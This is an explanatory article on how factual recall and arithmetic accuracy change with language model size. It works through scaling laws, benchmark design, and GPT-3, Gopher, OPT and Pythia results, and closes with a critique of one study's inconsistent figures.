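# How factual recall and arithmetic scale with the size of language models

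## What counts as factual recall, what counts as arithmetic, and how is each measured?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The largest models are more than a thousand times the size of the smallest, and larger models generally do better on tests, but not all their abilities improve at the same rate. Recalling a fact, such as who won a prize, depends on what a model has stored, while adding two numbers depends on whether it can carry out a method. Researchers disagree about which of these abilities gains more from size, partly because they measure size and sort test questions into the two groups in different ways.

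### Parameters, tokens and loss

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of the model's size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes eight models trained at OpenAI, ranging from 125 million parameters to the 175 billion of GPT-3. Each uses all its weights on every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model has its weights split into blocks and uses only a few blocks at a time, so it has fewer active parameters than total parameters.

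Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Training data is measured in tokens, and GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion of them. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. Most publicly used models are trained further to follow instructions or to reason, and many offer a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

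Model size and the amount of data determine how much compute training takes. For every token processed, each parameter requires about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) to run the model and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Total compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 operations.

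Training lowers a model's cross-entropy loss, which is the average penalty for its predictions over a large body of text. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, the penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and 4.61 if it was 0.01. Researchers can also compute the loss for the answers to a test.

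Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having a finite number of training tokens. Researchers call a fitted formula like this a scaling law.

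Chinchilla, a model that the same team trained with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, is a convenient example. The constants in the original paper fit its own data poorly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting software stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated them as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the size term for Chinchilla is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, so the predicted loss is 1.97, which means a typical probability of about one in seven on the correct next token.

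Gopher, an earlier model that used about the same compute, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its size term is smaller (0.050) and its data term larger (0.132), giving a total predicted loss of 2.00, which is higher than the smaller model's. The compute-optimal size is the parameter count that gives the lowest predicted loss for a fixed amount of compute. With the corrected constants, it corresponds to around 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this ratio hardly changes with the compute budget because α and β are nearly equal.

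Developers often ignore this optimum on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a small model trained far past it is cheap to run. Two models with the same parameter count may therefore have been trained on very different amounts of text, so comparing them by size alone can mislead.

The constants are also less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Besiroglu and colleagues worked from 240 data points that they read off a published graph, and their standard error on B is 1,293. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the compute gap widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs being predicted.

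Even if the formula fit perfectly, it could not predict performance on any single task. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) describes loss on general text as effectively a weighted combination of everything a model should learn, and the weight on any one skill can be tiny. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answers a probability of 0.01 to giving them 0.99. Its arithmetic is now nearly perfect, but its average loss has dropped by less than 0.005. By the formula, doubling Chinchilla's parameter count on the same data would lower the loss by about 0.017, but we couldn't tell from that figure whether sums, dates or grammar had improved. Predicting accuracy on a particular task takes a separate formula, called a downstream scaling law, with its own evidence.

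### Can the answer be derived?

Factual recall means producing a stored fact that nobody could work out from the question or from other facts. Procedural capability, which includes arithmetic, means carrying out a method that works on inputs the model has never seen. A question tests procedural capability if a careful person who had never seen it could derive the answer, and factual recall if they could not. Anyone who can add can work out that 48 + 76 = 124, but to name Michio Sugeno as the 2010 winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, a person must already have learned it.

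A model can recall a rule of arithmetic and still fail to apply it. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with the start of PEMDAS, the school mnemonic for the order of arithmetic operations. GPT-3 completed the list correctly, but when given (1 + 1) × 2, it answered 3 instead of 4.

Some questions, such as those in the multiplication table, are harder to classify. Seven times eight can be derived by adding up seven eights, but most adults remember that it is 56, and a model may do the same. The derivability test classifies the question but doesn't show how a given model answered it. A correct answer doesn't show whether the model calculated or remembered it when the numbers are small. Memory becomes an implausible explanation as the numbers grow, since there are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000 and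 ten billion below 100,000.

Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 could have memorized the answers to their arithmetic test. They searched the training data for the test's 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 subtractions, and found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. Many of the model's wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which looks more like an error in calculation than in recall.

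That evidence rules out the possibility that the model copied most of its answers, but it does not establish that the model had a general method. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that accuracy on arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers in the problem appear in text. The accuracy of a true addition procedure would not depend on that frequency. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) found that Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, had not learned general rules for adding two numbers. At least for models of this kind, a score on an addition test probably reflects both method and familiarity with the numbers.

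Giving the year a company was founded is normally recall, because nothing else about a company determines the date. But if the question mentions that the company celebrated its centenary in 1975, subtraction is enough. Background knowledge can also narrow the range. Someone who knows that the company was founded to make transistors can rule out 1890 without knowing the year. This earns no credit when the question requires the exact year, but it helps a good deal when the question offers four options.

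Word problems tend to require more arithmetic than recall. One question in the test that Hendrycks and colleagues built has a red light blinking every two seconds, a yellow one every three and a blue one every five, and asks how many times all three blink together during a seven-minute dance, counting the start and the end. The only fact the solver has to recall is that a minute has sixty seconds. The rest is arithmetic. The lights blink together every 30 seconds, which gives 14 times after the start and 15 in all.

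An exam question that relies on a theorem can be hard to classify because it needs recall first and then a procedure. An abstract algebra question from the same test asks for which c the structure Z₃[x]/(x² + c) is a field, where Z₃ is the numbers 0, 1 and 2 with arithmetic modulo 3. A student who remembers the relevant theorem knows that this happens exactly when x² + c has no root in Z₃. Substituting 0, 1 and 2 for x with each candidate c then shows that only c = 1 works. A student could derive the theorem, but few would do so in an exam, and the definition of a field is a convention that has to be learned.

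Derivability is thus a matter of degree. Questions differ in how much the solver must already have stored and how many steps the derivation then takes. A thinking mode lets a model work through the steps, but it cannot supply Sugeno's name if the weights do not hold it. Researchers call the amount of such information a model can store its knowledge capacity, and they measure it in bits.

### What the test questions look like

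A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on model size and accuracy.

| Benchmark | One item, paraphrased | Answer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Which 1961 commando film took its inspiration from the Dodecanese Campaign? | *The Guns of Navarone* | Free response |
| Natural Questions | What colour was John Wilkes Booth's hair? | Jet-black | Free response |
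| SimpleQA | On which US station did the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect* debut? | KVOS-TV | Free response |
| MMLU | From which pharyngeal arches does the hyoid bone develop? | The second and third | Four options |
| Multi-digit addition | What is 48 plus 76? | 124 | Free response |
| GSM8K | Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many in total? | 72 | Free response |

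*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a reading test with about 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts and documents containing the answers. Researchers who want to measure what a model has stored leave out the documents, which they call closed-book testing. They also use Natural Questions closed-book. It consists of queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia.

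By 2024 both had become too easy for the best models. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a harder set of 4,326 questions. The team kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer and at least one of four responses from OpenAI's models was wrong. Selecting questions that models got wrong lowers scores by design, so SimpleQA scores cannot be compared directly with TriviaQA scores. The team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later removed duplicates, corrected labels and cut the set to 1,000 questions.

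SimpleQA also records whether a model tried to answer. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35%. Counting only the questions each attempted, Claude was right more often, 44.5% against 38.0%. Accuracy over all the questions therefore depends on how often a model guesses as well as how many facts it has stored, and training after the base model can change how often it guesses without adding facts.

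The addition test is much simpler to build. Brown and colleagues drew pairs of numbers at random, made 2,000 problems for each length, and gave credit only for the exact answer. Under this exact match scoring, a five-digit sum with one wrong digit counts the same as gibberish. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 multi-step school word problems. Models usually write out their working, but only the final number counts towards the score.

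MMLU, the test from Hendrycks and colleagues, differs from the other tests. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, each with four options. The scoring software usually compares the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D and takes the most probable letter as the answer, so the model doesn't write one.

Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU's four-choice questions but almost zero on free-response questions like TriviaQA's. If a model either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the four choices, GPT-3's MMLU score of 43.9% would correspond to knowing about a quarter of the answers. This conversion is rough, because real models have partial knowledge and don't guess evenly, but it shows why MMLU and TriviaQA scores should not be plotted on the same axis without some adjustment.

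Scores also depend on how the question is presented to the model. In few-shot prompting, the tester puts a few solved examples before the real question. An addition prompt might contain 15 + 85 = 100 and 65 + 12 = 77, followed by 43 + 90 =. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give, but do not change its weights. Zero-shot prompting gives an instruction and no examples, and one-shot prompting gives a single example.

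Adding examples to the prompt can raise scores substantially, even on questions about stored facts. GPT-3 scored 14.6% on Natural Questions zero-shot and 29.9% few-shot, with the same weights. On TriviaQA the gain was smaller, from 64.3% to 71.2%. Comparing one model's zero-shot score with another's few-shot score can therefore produce a difference that has nothing to do with size.

### Is MMLU a test of knowledge?

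Of the six benchmarks, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA mostly test recall, while addition and GSM8K mostly test procedure. MMLU tests both by design. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced it, states that a high score takes extensive world knowledge and problem-solving ability. MMLU's headline score averages over both kinds of question, including the ones about the hyoid bone and the blinking lights.

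Later researchers have nonetheless used MMLU to represent either factual recall or arithmetic. *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) labelled 250 questions from college mathematics, high school mathematics and abstract algebra "knowledge-intensive" and compared them with arithmetic as the procedural task. Roberts and colleagues classified subjects in almost the opposite way. They kept an MMLU subject as a measure of knowledge only if answering accurately required prior knowledge of the field, and they dropped subjects that tested reasoning or that they could not classify with confidence. They kept 33 of the 57 subjects, none of them mathematics, so all three of Marín's subjects were excluded.

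In a third usage, some comparisons of older and newer models treat all of MMLU as a procedural benchmark, alongside HumanEval, which tests the writing of short programs. Models of a given size have improved on both over the years, but their recall of obscure facts has not improved.

Roberts and colleagues' filter comes closest of the three to the derivability test, but it is imperfect. They kept college physics, where a sample question asks for the voltage at the junction of two wires of different length and thickness. The solver has to remember how resistance depends on a wire's dimensions and then calculate. Roberts and colleagues concede that it is hard to say exactly which skill a dataset measures. Marín's label is harder to defend. Mathematics questions do need stored definitions and theorems, but so does almost any exam, and the question about blinking lights needs hardly any.

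Whether a question is labelled as knowledge or procedure can change the conclusion. Marín reports that as models grew, accuracy on the mathematics questions stayed flat while accuracy on arithmetic rose. The paper labels the mathematics questions as knowledge and arithmetic as procedure, so under its labels knowledge stalled while procedure improved. If the mathematics questions are also procedural, the results compare an easier procedure with a harder one and are little evidence about factual recall. Running the same models on a closed-book test such as TriviaQA would test the claim about knowledge far more directly.

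## How did the two kinds of accuracy grow with size in the first large model families?

The clearest early evidence comes from model families, which are sets of models of different sizes that one team trained with nearly the same data and method. Differences in accuracy within a family therefore mostly reflect size. Comparing models from two companies mixes the effect of size with differences in training text and technique. The results here date from 2020 to 2022. The models are long obsolete, but the debate about facts and arithmetic started from the shapes of their accuracy curves.

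### GPT-3's eight sizes

OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on the same mix of text for 300 billion tokens each. Besides size, the main differences were that the larger models processed more text between updates to the weights, and each update was smaller. Brown and colleagues then gave every model the same tests. The table shows few-shot accuracy, with 64 solved examples in the prompt for TriviaQA and 50 for addition.

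| Parameters | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 4.1% | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 3.5% | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 4.5% | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 8.9% | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 11.9% | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 55.5% | 8.4% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 100% | 80.4% |

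The sizes are unevenly spaced, so the raw differences between rows are misleading. A fairer comparison is the gain per tenfold increase in parameters, which is the change in accuracy divided by the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two sizes. For example, 13 billion is 1.94 times 6.7 billion, and the logarithm of 1.94 is 0.288. TriviaQA accuracy rose by 5.9 points over that step, so the gain is 5.9 / 0.288, or about 20 points per tenfold increase. Two-digit addition rose by 43.6 points over the same step, a rate of 151. (A rate can exceed 100 when the step is much smaller than tenfold.)

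| Step | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 to 350 million | 21 | 5 | 1 |
| 350 to 760 million | 30 | −2 | 0 |
| 760 million to 1.3 billion | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| 1.3 to 2.7 billion | 32 | 14 | 1 |
| 2.7 to 6.7 billion | 24 | 8 | 0 |
| 6.7 to 13 billion | 20 | 151 | 26 |
| 13 to 175 billion | 12 | 39 | 64 |
| Whole range | 20 | 31 | 26 |

Over the whole range, addition accuracy rose more per tenfold increase in parameters than trivia accuracy did, but much less evenly. TriviaQA accuracy rose by 20 to 32 points per tenfold increase at every step up to 13 billion parameters. Three-digit addition barely improved over the first six sizes, going from 3 correct answers out of 2,000 to 18, and then rose to 168 and 1,608 at the next two. The small dip in two-digit addition at 760 million parameters is only 12 problems out of 2,000 and is probably noise.

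A straight line through the scores of the smallest and sixth-smallest models, plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts that a model with 175 billion parameters would score 88% on TriviaQA and 20% on two-digit addition. The actual scores were 71% and 100%, so the prediction was 17 points too high for trivia and 80 points too low for addition.

Trivia accuracy grew more slowly over the last step, at 12 points per tenfold increase in size. The remaining questions may have been harder, or the largest model may have had too little data for its size, since it was trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter and the smallest on 2,400. Either explanation fits these scores. Growth slowed less on Natural Questions, another closed-book test. Accuracy there rose from 1.7% to 29.9%, with a gain of between 6 and 14 points per tenfold increase at every step.

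*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) uses three-digit addition as an example of a specific ability that appears abruptly while performance over many tasks improves smoothly. The paper compares this to weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a particular day. A TriviaQA score is an average over thousands of unrelated facts, whereas addition problems all depend on much the same method.

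The size at which addition accuracy rose sharply also depended on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 15.4% of two-digit additions with no examples, 73.0% with one and 55.5% with fifty. Brown and colleagues do not explain why accuracy fell between one example and fifty. With no examples, most of the rise came after 13 billion parameters. Accuracy was 2.5% at 6.7 billion, 15.4% at 13 billion and 76.9% at the next size up. Thirteen billion is therefore not a fixed threshold for learning to add, even within this family. On TriviaQA, extra examples helped the same model, which scored 41.8% with none, 51.3% with one and 57.5% with 64. The curve of TriviaQA accuracy against model size had a similar shape in all three settings.

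Accuracy did not jump for every procedure. The 175-billion model got only 25.5% of four-digit additions and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, so accuracy on harder arithmetic had only begun to rise at the largest size. Brown and colleagues also tested word puzzles, including one in which the model had to restore a word whose letters had been rotated, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably". Accuracy on this puzzle rose fairly steadily with size, from 4.6% to 37.9%. On another, which required reversing a word spelled backwards, every model scored under 1%. Restoring a rotated word takes knowledge of English vocabulary as well as a method, so it is a mixed case under the derivability test. Still, the GPT-3 results support the claim that accuracy jumps with size much better for addition than for procedures in general.

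### Why Gopher seemed to show the opposite

A year later, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) reported in *Scaling Language Models* that arithmetic was one of the things that size helped least. They trained six models with between 44 million and 280 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same dataset. They compared the largest, Gopher, with the best of the smaller models on 152 tasks. Gopher's score was more than 25% better, in relative terms, on 79 tasks and no better on 16. The biggest gains were in medicine, science, technology, the social sciences and the humanities. Mathematics, logical reasoning and common sense gained less, although for common sense this was largely because the smaller models already did well.

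Closed-book recall followed the GPT-3 pattern. With 64 examples in the prompt, TriviaQA accuracy across the six sizes was 1.0%, 3.8%, 8.6%, 18.8%, 36.1% and 57.2%. From 7.1 to 280 billion parameters, accuracy rose 13 points per tenfold increase in size, close to GPT-3's rate of 12 points over its last step.

The finding about arithmetic comes mostly from BIG-bench, a collection of tests contributed by researchers at many institutions. Its contributors tagged tasks with keywords, and Rae and colleagues averaged the scores under each keyword. They used 62 multiple-choice tasks, with five examples in the prompt. The averages below come from their scores for individual tasks.

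| Keyword | Tasks | 7.1 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Movie Recommendation, Hindu Knowledge | 35.8% | 65.3% |
| Arithmetic | Navigate, Evaluating Information Essentiality | 31.8% | 33.9% |
| Algebra | Evaluating Information Essentiality | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Multi-step task | StrategyQA, Logic Grid Puzzle, Evaluating Information Essentiality | 34.3% | 37.6% |

This need not contradict GPT-3's results, in which accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% to 100% over a similar range of sizes, because neither task under "arithmetic" is a plain sum. In Navigate, the model must decide whether a list of walking directions leads back to the starting point. In Evaluating Information Essentiality, it must decide which of the supplied statements are enough to answer a question. The second task also makes up the whole algebra result and a third of the multi-step result,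 so the three flat rows are much less independent than they look.

The scoring also differed. GPT-3 had to write the exact sum, while Gopher only had to give the right option a higher probability than the others. On Navigate's yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50%, all six models scored between 48% and 52%. They had apparently learned nothing useful for that task, but they might still have been able to add 48 and 76.

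Rae and colleagues had no model between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters, so they could not have located a threshold in that gap. Testing plain addition at those two sizes could still have revealed a large rise, so the spacing of the sizes is not what hid a jump. Gopher might also have been worse at sums than GPT-3. When Gopher did worse than an earlier model at predicting a body of mathematics text, the team suggested that the way it split numbers into tokens might be the cause.

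The two teams' results agree on the mathematics questions they both used. Gopher beat GPT-3 on 55 of MMLU's 57 subjects. The exceptions were abstract algebra and high school mathematics, on which both models did very badly. Within the Gopher family, accuracy on these two subjects did not improve with size.

Rae and colleagues concluded that scale alone was unlikely to produce a breakthrough in some kinds of mathematical and logical reasoning. Their evidence supports this for models of up to 280 billion parameters that choose an answer without writing out any working, but it is not evidence that addition fails to improve with size.

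The memorization row also needs some caution, because choosing a film similar to those in a given list is not recall of a single stored fact. Hindu Knowledge is a better example, with questions such as which words complete a line of a particular chant. Accuracy on it was 18.8%, 23.6%, 27.9%, 30.3% and 37.0% for the five smaller models, and 80.0% for Gopher. It rose by 27 points per tenfold increase in size over the last step, compared with at most 11 over any earlier step. So recall began to improve much faster with size on this multiple-choice test, while its improvement on TriviaQA slowed in the same family of models.

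### Measuring steady growth and breakthroughs

By 2022, BIG-bench had grown to 204 tasks. Its organisers ran several model families on it, with sizes from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), by one of the contributors, summarises the main pattern. Tasks that relied heavily on knowledge or memorization improved gradually and predictably, while breakthroughs at particular sizes came on tasks with several steps or components, or with brittle metrics. A brittle metric, such as exact match, gives little or no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

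The project also defined two measures, linearity and breakthroughness, to describe the shape of a curve. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use the same definitions. Let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be a family's scores from the smallest model to the largest, and let each step be yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ. Then:

I = ±(highest score − lowest score)

Linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

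Breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

The sign of I is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one, and negative if it is smaller.

The two measures differ only in that linearity uses the mean and breakthroughness uses the median. Eight sizes give seven steps. If all seven are equal, the mean and the median are the same and both measures equal 7, the highest linearity possible for a curve that never falls. If the whole improvement comes in one step, that step makes the mean large, and linearity drops to √7, or about 2.6. The median stays close to zero because most steps are, so breakthroughness becomes very large.

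For GPT-3 on TriviaQA, the steps are 9.34, 10.2, 5.6, 10.2, 9.3, 5.9 and 13.7 points. Their squares have a mean of 90.8 and a median of 87.2, whose square roots are 9.53 and 9.34. The total improvement is 64.24 points, so linearity is 64.24 / 9.53 = 6.7 and breakthroughness is 64.24 / 9.34 = 6.9. For two-digit addition, the steps are 2.1, −0.6, 1.0, 4.4, 3.0, 43.6 and 44.5 points. The two large steps raise the square root of the mean to 23.7, while the square root of the median is only 3.0.

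| GPT-3 task | Total improvement (points) | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.2 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| Two-digit addition | 98.0 | 4.1 | 32.7 |
| Three-digit addition | 80.3 | 2.9 | 321 |

The measures match the shapes of the curves, but their exact values deserve little weight. The value of 321 for three-digit addition comes from dividing by a median step of 0.25 points, or five problems out of 2,000. A median step of ten problems would have given about 160. The rotated-letter puzzle has a linearity of 6.1 and a breakthroughness of 7.2, much closer to the values for TriviaQA than to those for addition.

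A more serious weakness is that neither formula includes the sizes of the models. GPT-3's last step is a 13-fold increase in parameters and the one before it is less than a doubling, yet both count as one step. This is why TriviaQA gets nearly the highest possible linearity even though its gain per tenfold increase in parameters fell by about half at the end. The opposite happens with Gopher on Hindu Knowledge, which scores 3.1 for linearity and 12.6 for breakthroughness. With six model sizes, equal gains in accuracy at each step would give 5 on both measures. Part of the apparent breakthrough is real, but part arises because the last step is a 39-fold increase in parameters.

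*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) looked for the two patterns during training. It followed 12 BIG-bench tasks with a linear pattern and 6 with a breakthrough pattern, and plotted accuracy against perplexity on general text, where perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy loss. As perplexity fell, accuracy rose gradually on the linear tasks, while on the breakthrough tasks it rose steeply once perplexity dropped below 8, a loss of about 2.08. The contrast therefore also appears as a model of fixed size trains.

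### How far the pattern holds in other families

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. One example came from a BIG-bench arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Scores stayed close to zero until 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 models and 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model family. This roughly fivefold difference is hard to explain if parameter count alone decides when a model can do arithmetic.

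In the same survey, scores on MMLU, much of which tests knowledge, did not rise smoothly with size. GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models of around 10 billion parameters or fewer averaged no better than guessing, while the largest models did far better. The smaller GPT-3 models had evidently stored facts, since they could already answer a good share of TriviaQA questions. Their chance-level MMLU scores therefore probably reflect the difficulty of the questions, trouble with the multiple-choice format, or both.

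Some arithmetic results are exceptions as well. PaLM, a Google family of up to 540 billion parameters, set records on three tests of arithmetic reasoning, and Wei and colleagues describe its curves on them as smooth and predictable, like GPT-3's on TriviaQA. Results from the early families firmly support a contrast between free-response trivia and short sums scored by exact match. The broader contrast between knowledge and procedure is a tendency with clear exceptions on both sides.

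### What eight points cannot show

The contrast between TriviaQA and addition comes from one training run at each size. A second run with the same size and data but a different seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, would start from different weights and could use the text in a different order. If these choices affect addition much more than trivia, a curve based on single runs could look smoother or more sudden than the typical one.

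Zhao and colleagues tested this on small models, training 200 of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits in training and 40 in the test. To make the task learnable, they had the models write the answer backwards and gave them hints marking each digit's position. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs solving most of the longer problems and others failing. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, but the share of runs scoring above 20% rose more gradually.

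In a similar experiment on counting, changing the random seed changed the shape of the curve, even with identical data and training settings. Zhao and colleagues used the BIG-bench measures to pick out one seed whose scores rose almost in a straight line across sizes and another whose scores jumped.

They also found clusters on MMLU. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, replaced some of the final layers with random weights, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mix, 80 runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, depending on whether the model happened to learn to answer in the multiple-choice format. Runs that never learned it scored near zero, and the rest scored at or above the 25% chance level. The 1.5-billion model consistently scored around chance or better.

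These experiments used toy models and partly rebuilt ones, and adding 40-digit numbers after training on shorter ones is a different test from GPT-3's. Nobody has trained the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model 200 times, so we don't know whether its 55.5% on two-digit addition was typical. The trivia curve probably depends less on chance. Zhao and colleagues found that loss on the training text formed a single narrow cluster across seeds, and a score averaged over thousands of facts should vary less than one that depends on learning a single method.

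Training more models with different random seeds would still leave a large gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 55.5% to 100% between those sizes, but it could have been nearly perfect at 20 billion or still poor at 100 billion. With only two points, we also can't tell whether accuracy jumped abruptly or climbed quickly but smoothly. Exact match scoring may also make the rise look steeper than it was.

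The GPT-3 curves don't separate the effect of parameters from that of compute. Every model was trained on 300 billion tokens, so a model with ten times the parameters also used about ten times the compute. The rise at 13 billion parameters could equally be described as a rise at 2 × 10^22 operations. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train models of the same size on different numbers of tokens.

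## Why did one study find knowledge flat and arithmetic rising?

In October 2025, Marín reported that in two families of open models, larger models were better at arithmetic but scored almost no higher on knowledge. The choice of test explains most of the apparent conflict with the TriviaQA results for GPT-3 and Gopher, where larger models always recalled more. Marín's knowledge questions were mathematics problems with four options, and small models often fail multiple-choice questions for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. On free-response trivia, larger models in the same two families do recall more.

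### What Marín measured

Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 on two families of base models, OPT from Meta and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. The seven OPT models ranged from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, a 240-fold difference, and the five Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion. Pythia suits comparisons of size unusually well because its models were all trained on the same text in the same order, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pythia*. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3 and OPT.

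Each model answered 250 questions from each of three tests. The knowledge questions came from three MMLU mathematics subjects, and the procedural questions were multi-digit arithmetic. In the third test, Quora Question Pairs, the model had to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The table shows the results for OPT.

| Test | Accuracy, smallest to largest model | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
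| MMLU mathematics | Between 19.2% and 20.4% at every size | −31% (from 3.1 to 2.1) |
| Arithmetic | From 2.4% to 31% | −27% |
| Question pairs | Around 60% at every size | −16% |

The Pythia models followed the same pattern. Marín concluded that the models were learning to give wrong answers confidently on knowledge tasks, and that applications that depend on knowledge would benefit little from models with more than 1 or 2 billion parameters.

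To express the contrast as a number, Marín defined a "confidence-competence gap" ratio:

R = (|ΔL| / L₀) / (|ΔA| / A₀)

L₀ and A₀ are the initial loss and accuracy, and ΔL and ΔA are the changes as the models grow. A high ratio means that loss improved much more than accuracy, in relative terms. Marín gives a ratio of about 48 for MMLU mathematics and 0.26 for arithmetic.

Marín also replaced the attention patterns of one OPT model with those of another while it answered questions. These patterns determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. With patterns from the 2.7-billion model, the 6.7-billion model's accuracy fell from 43.8% to zero on MMLU, from 70% to 10% on arithmetic, and from 70% to 40% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage. With patterns from the larger model, the smaller model's accuracy fell from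 50% to 18.8% on MMLU and from 50% to 40% on HellaSwag, and stayed at 10% on arithmetic. Marín suggested that the models might store what they need for MMLU as brittle statistical patterns.

Marín acknowledges that the study doesn't explain why accuracy stayed flat and that it covers only two model families with similar designs. The collapse after swapping might mean only that models of different sizes are incompatible, or that the method was too crude. Marín describes the findings as limitations of specific implementations and leaves open whether they extend to other designs. The practical advice is less cautious, since it also covers GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT, which Marín did not test.

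### Some of the figures do not agree

The published ratios don't follow from Marín's results. On MMLU mathematics, loss fell by 31.1% and accuracy rose by 2.1% in relative terms, which gives a ratio of about 15, not the published 48. On arithmetic, loss fell by 26.6% and accuracy rose by 1,200%, which gives 0.02, not the published 0.26.

A test of 250 questions could not have produced a ratio of 48, because the gain would have to be about a third of a question. An accuracy of 19.2% is 48 correct answers, and one more is an improvement of 2.1%, so the whole gain on MMLU mathematics seems to be a single question. If the largest model had answered one fewer question correctly, the ratio would have been infinite. The ratio is too unstable to add anything to the statement that accuracy was flat.

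The swapping experiment has a similar problem. Its MMLU scores before swapping were 50% and 43.8%, but Marín reports about 20% for OPT models of every size in the main experiment. The 6.7-billion-parameter model's arithmetic score of 70% is also more than twice the 31% that the family reached in the main experiment. The most likely explanation is that the samples were very small. The MMLU scores of 50%, 43.8% and 18.8% match 8, 7 and 3 correct answers out of 16, and the scores on the other two tests are all multiples of 10%, as they would be with ten questions. With 16 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is 12.5 points.

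Even with larger samples, the collapse would be weak evidence about knowledge. Attention patterns can be moved between models of these two sizes because both have the same number of layers and of attention heads, the units within a layer that each compute their own pattern. But each model learned its patterns from a different random start. There is no reason to expect the tenth head in one model to do the same job as the tenth head in the other, so swapping their patterns should damage almost any ability. The larger model lost six of its seven correct answers even in arithmetic, the supposedly robust skill.

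### Why the scores were so similar

With 250 questions and an accuracy of about 20%, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 250), or about 2.5 percentage points. Differences of a few points between model sizes could therefore easily go unnoticed. But the OPT scores vary oddly little, from 48 to 51 correct answers. If seven models had guessed independently, the best and worst would typically have been about 17 questions apart.

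The models must have given largely the same answers, perhaps because they all chose the same letter almost every time. Their accuracy would then roughly equal the share of questions with that letter as the right answer, at every size and regardless of what the models knew. It could also fall below 25%, because the right answers in a sample of 250 questions are rarely spread evenly over the four letters.

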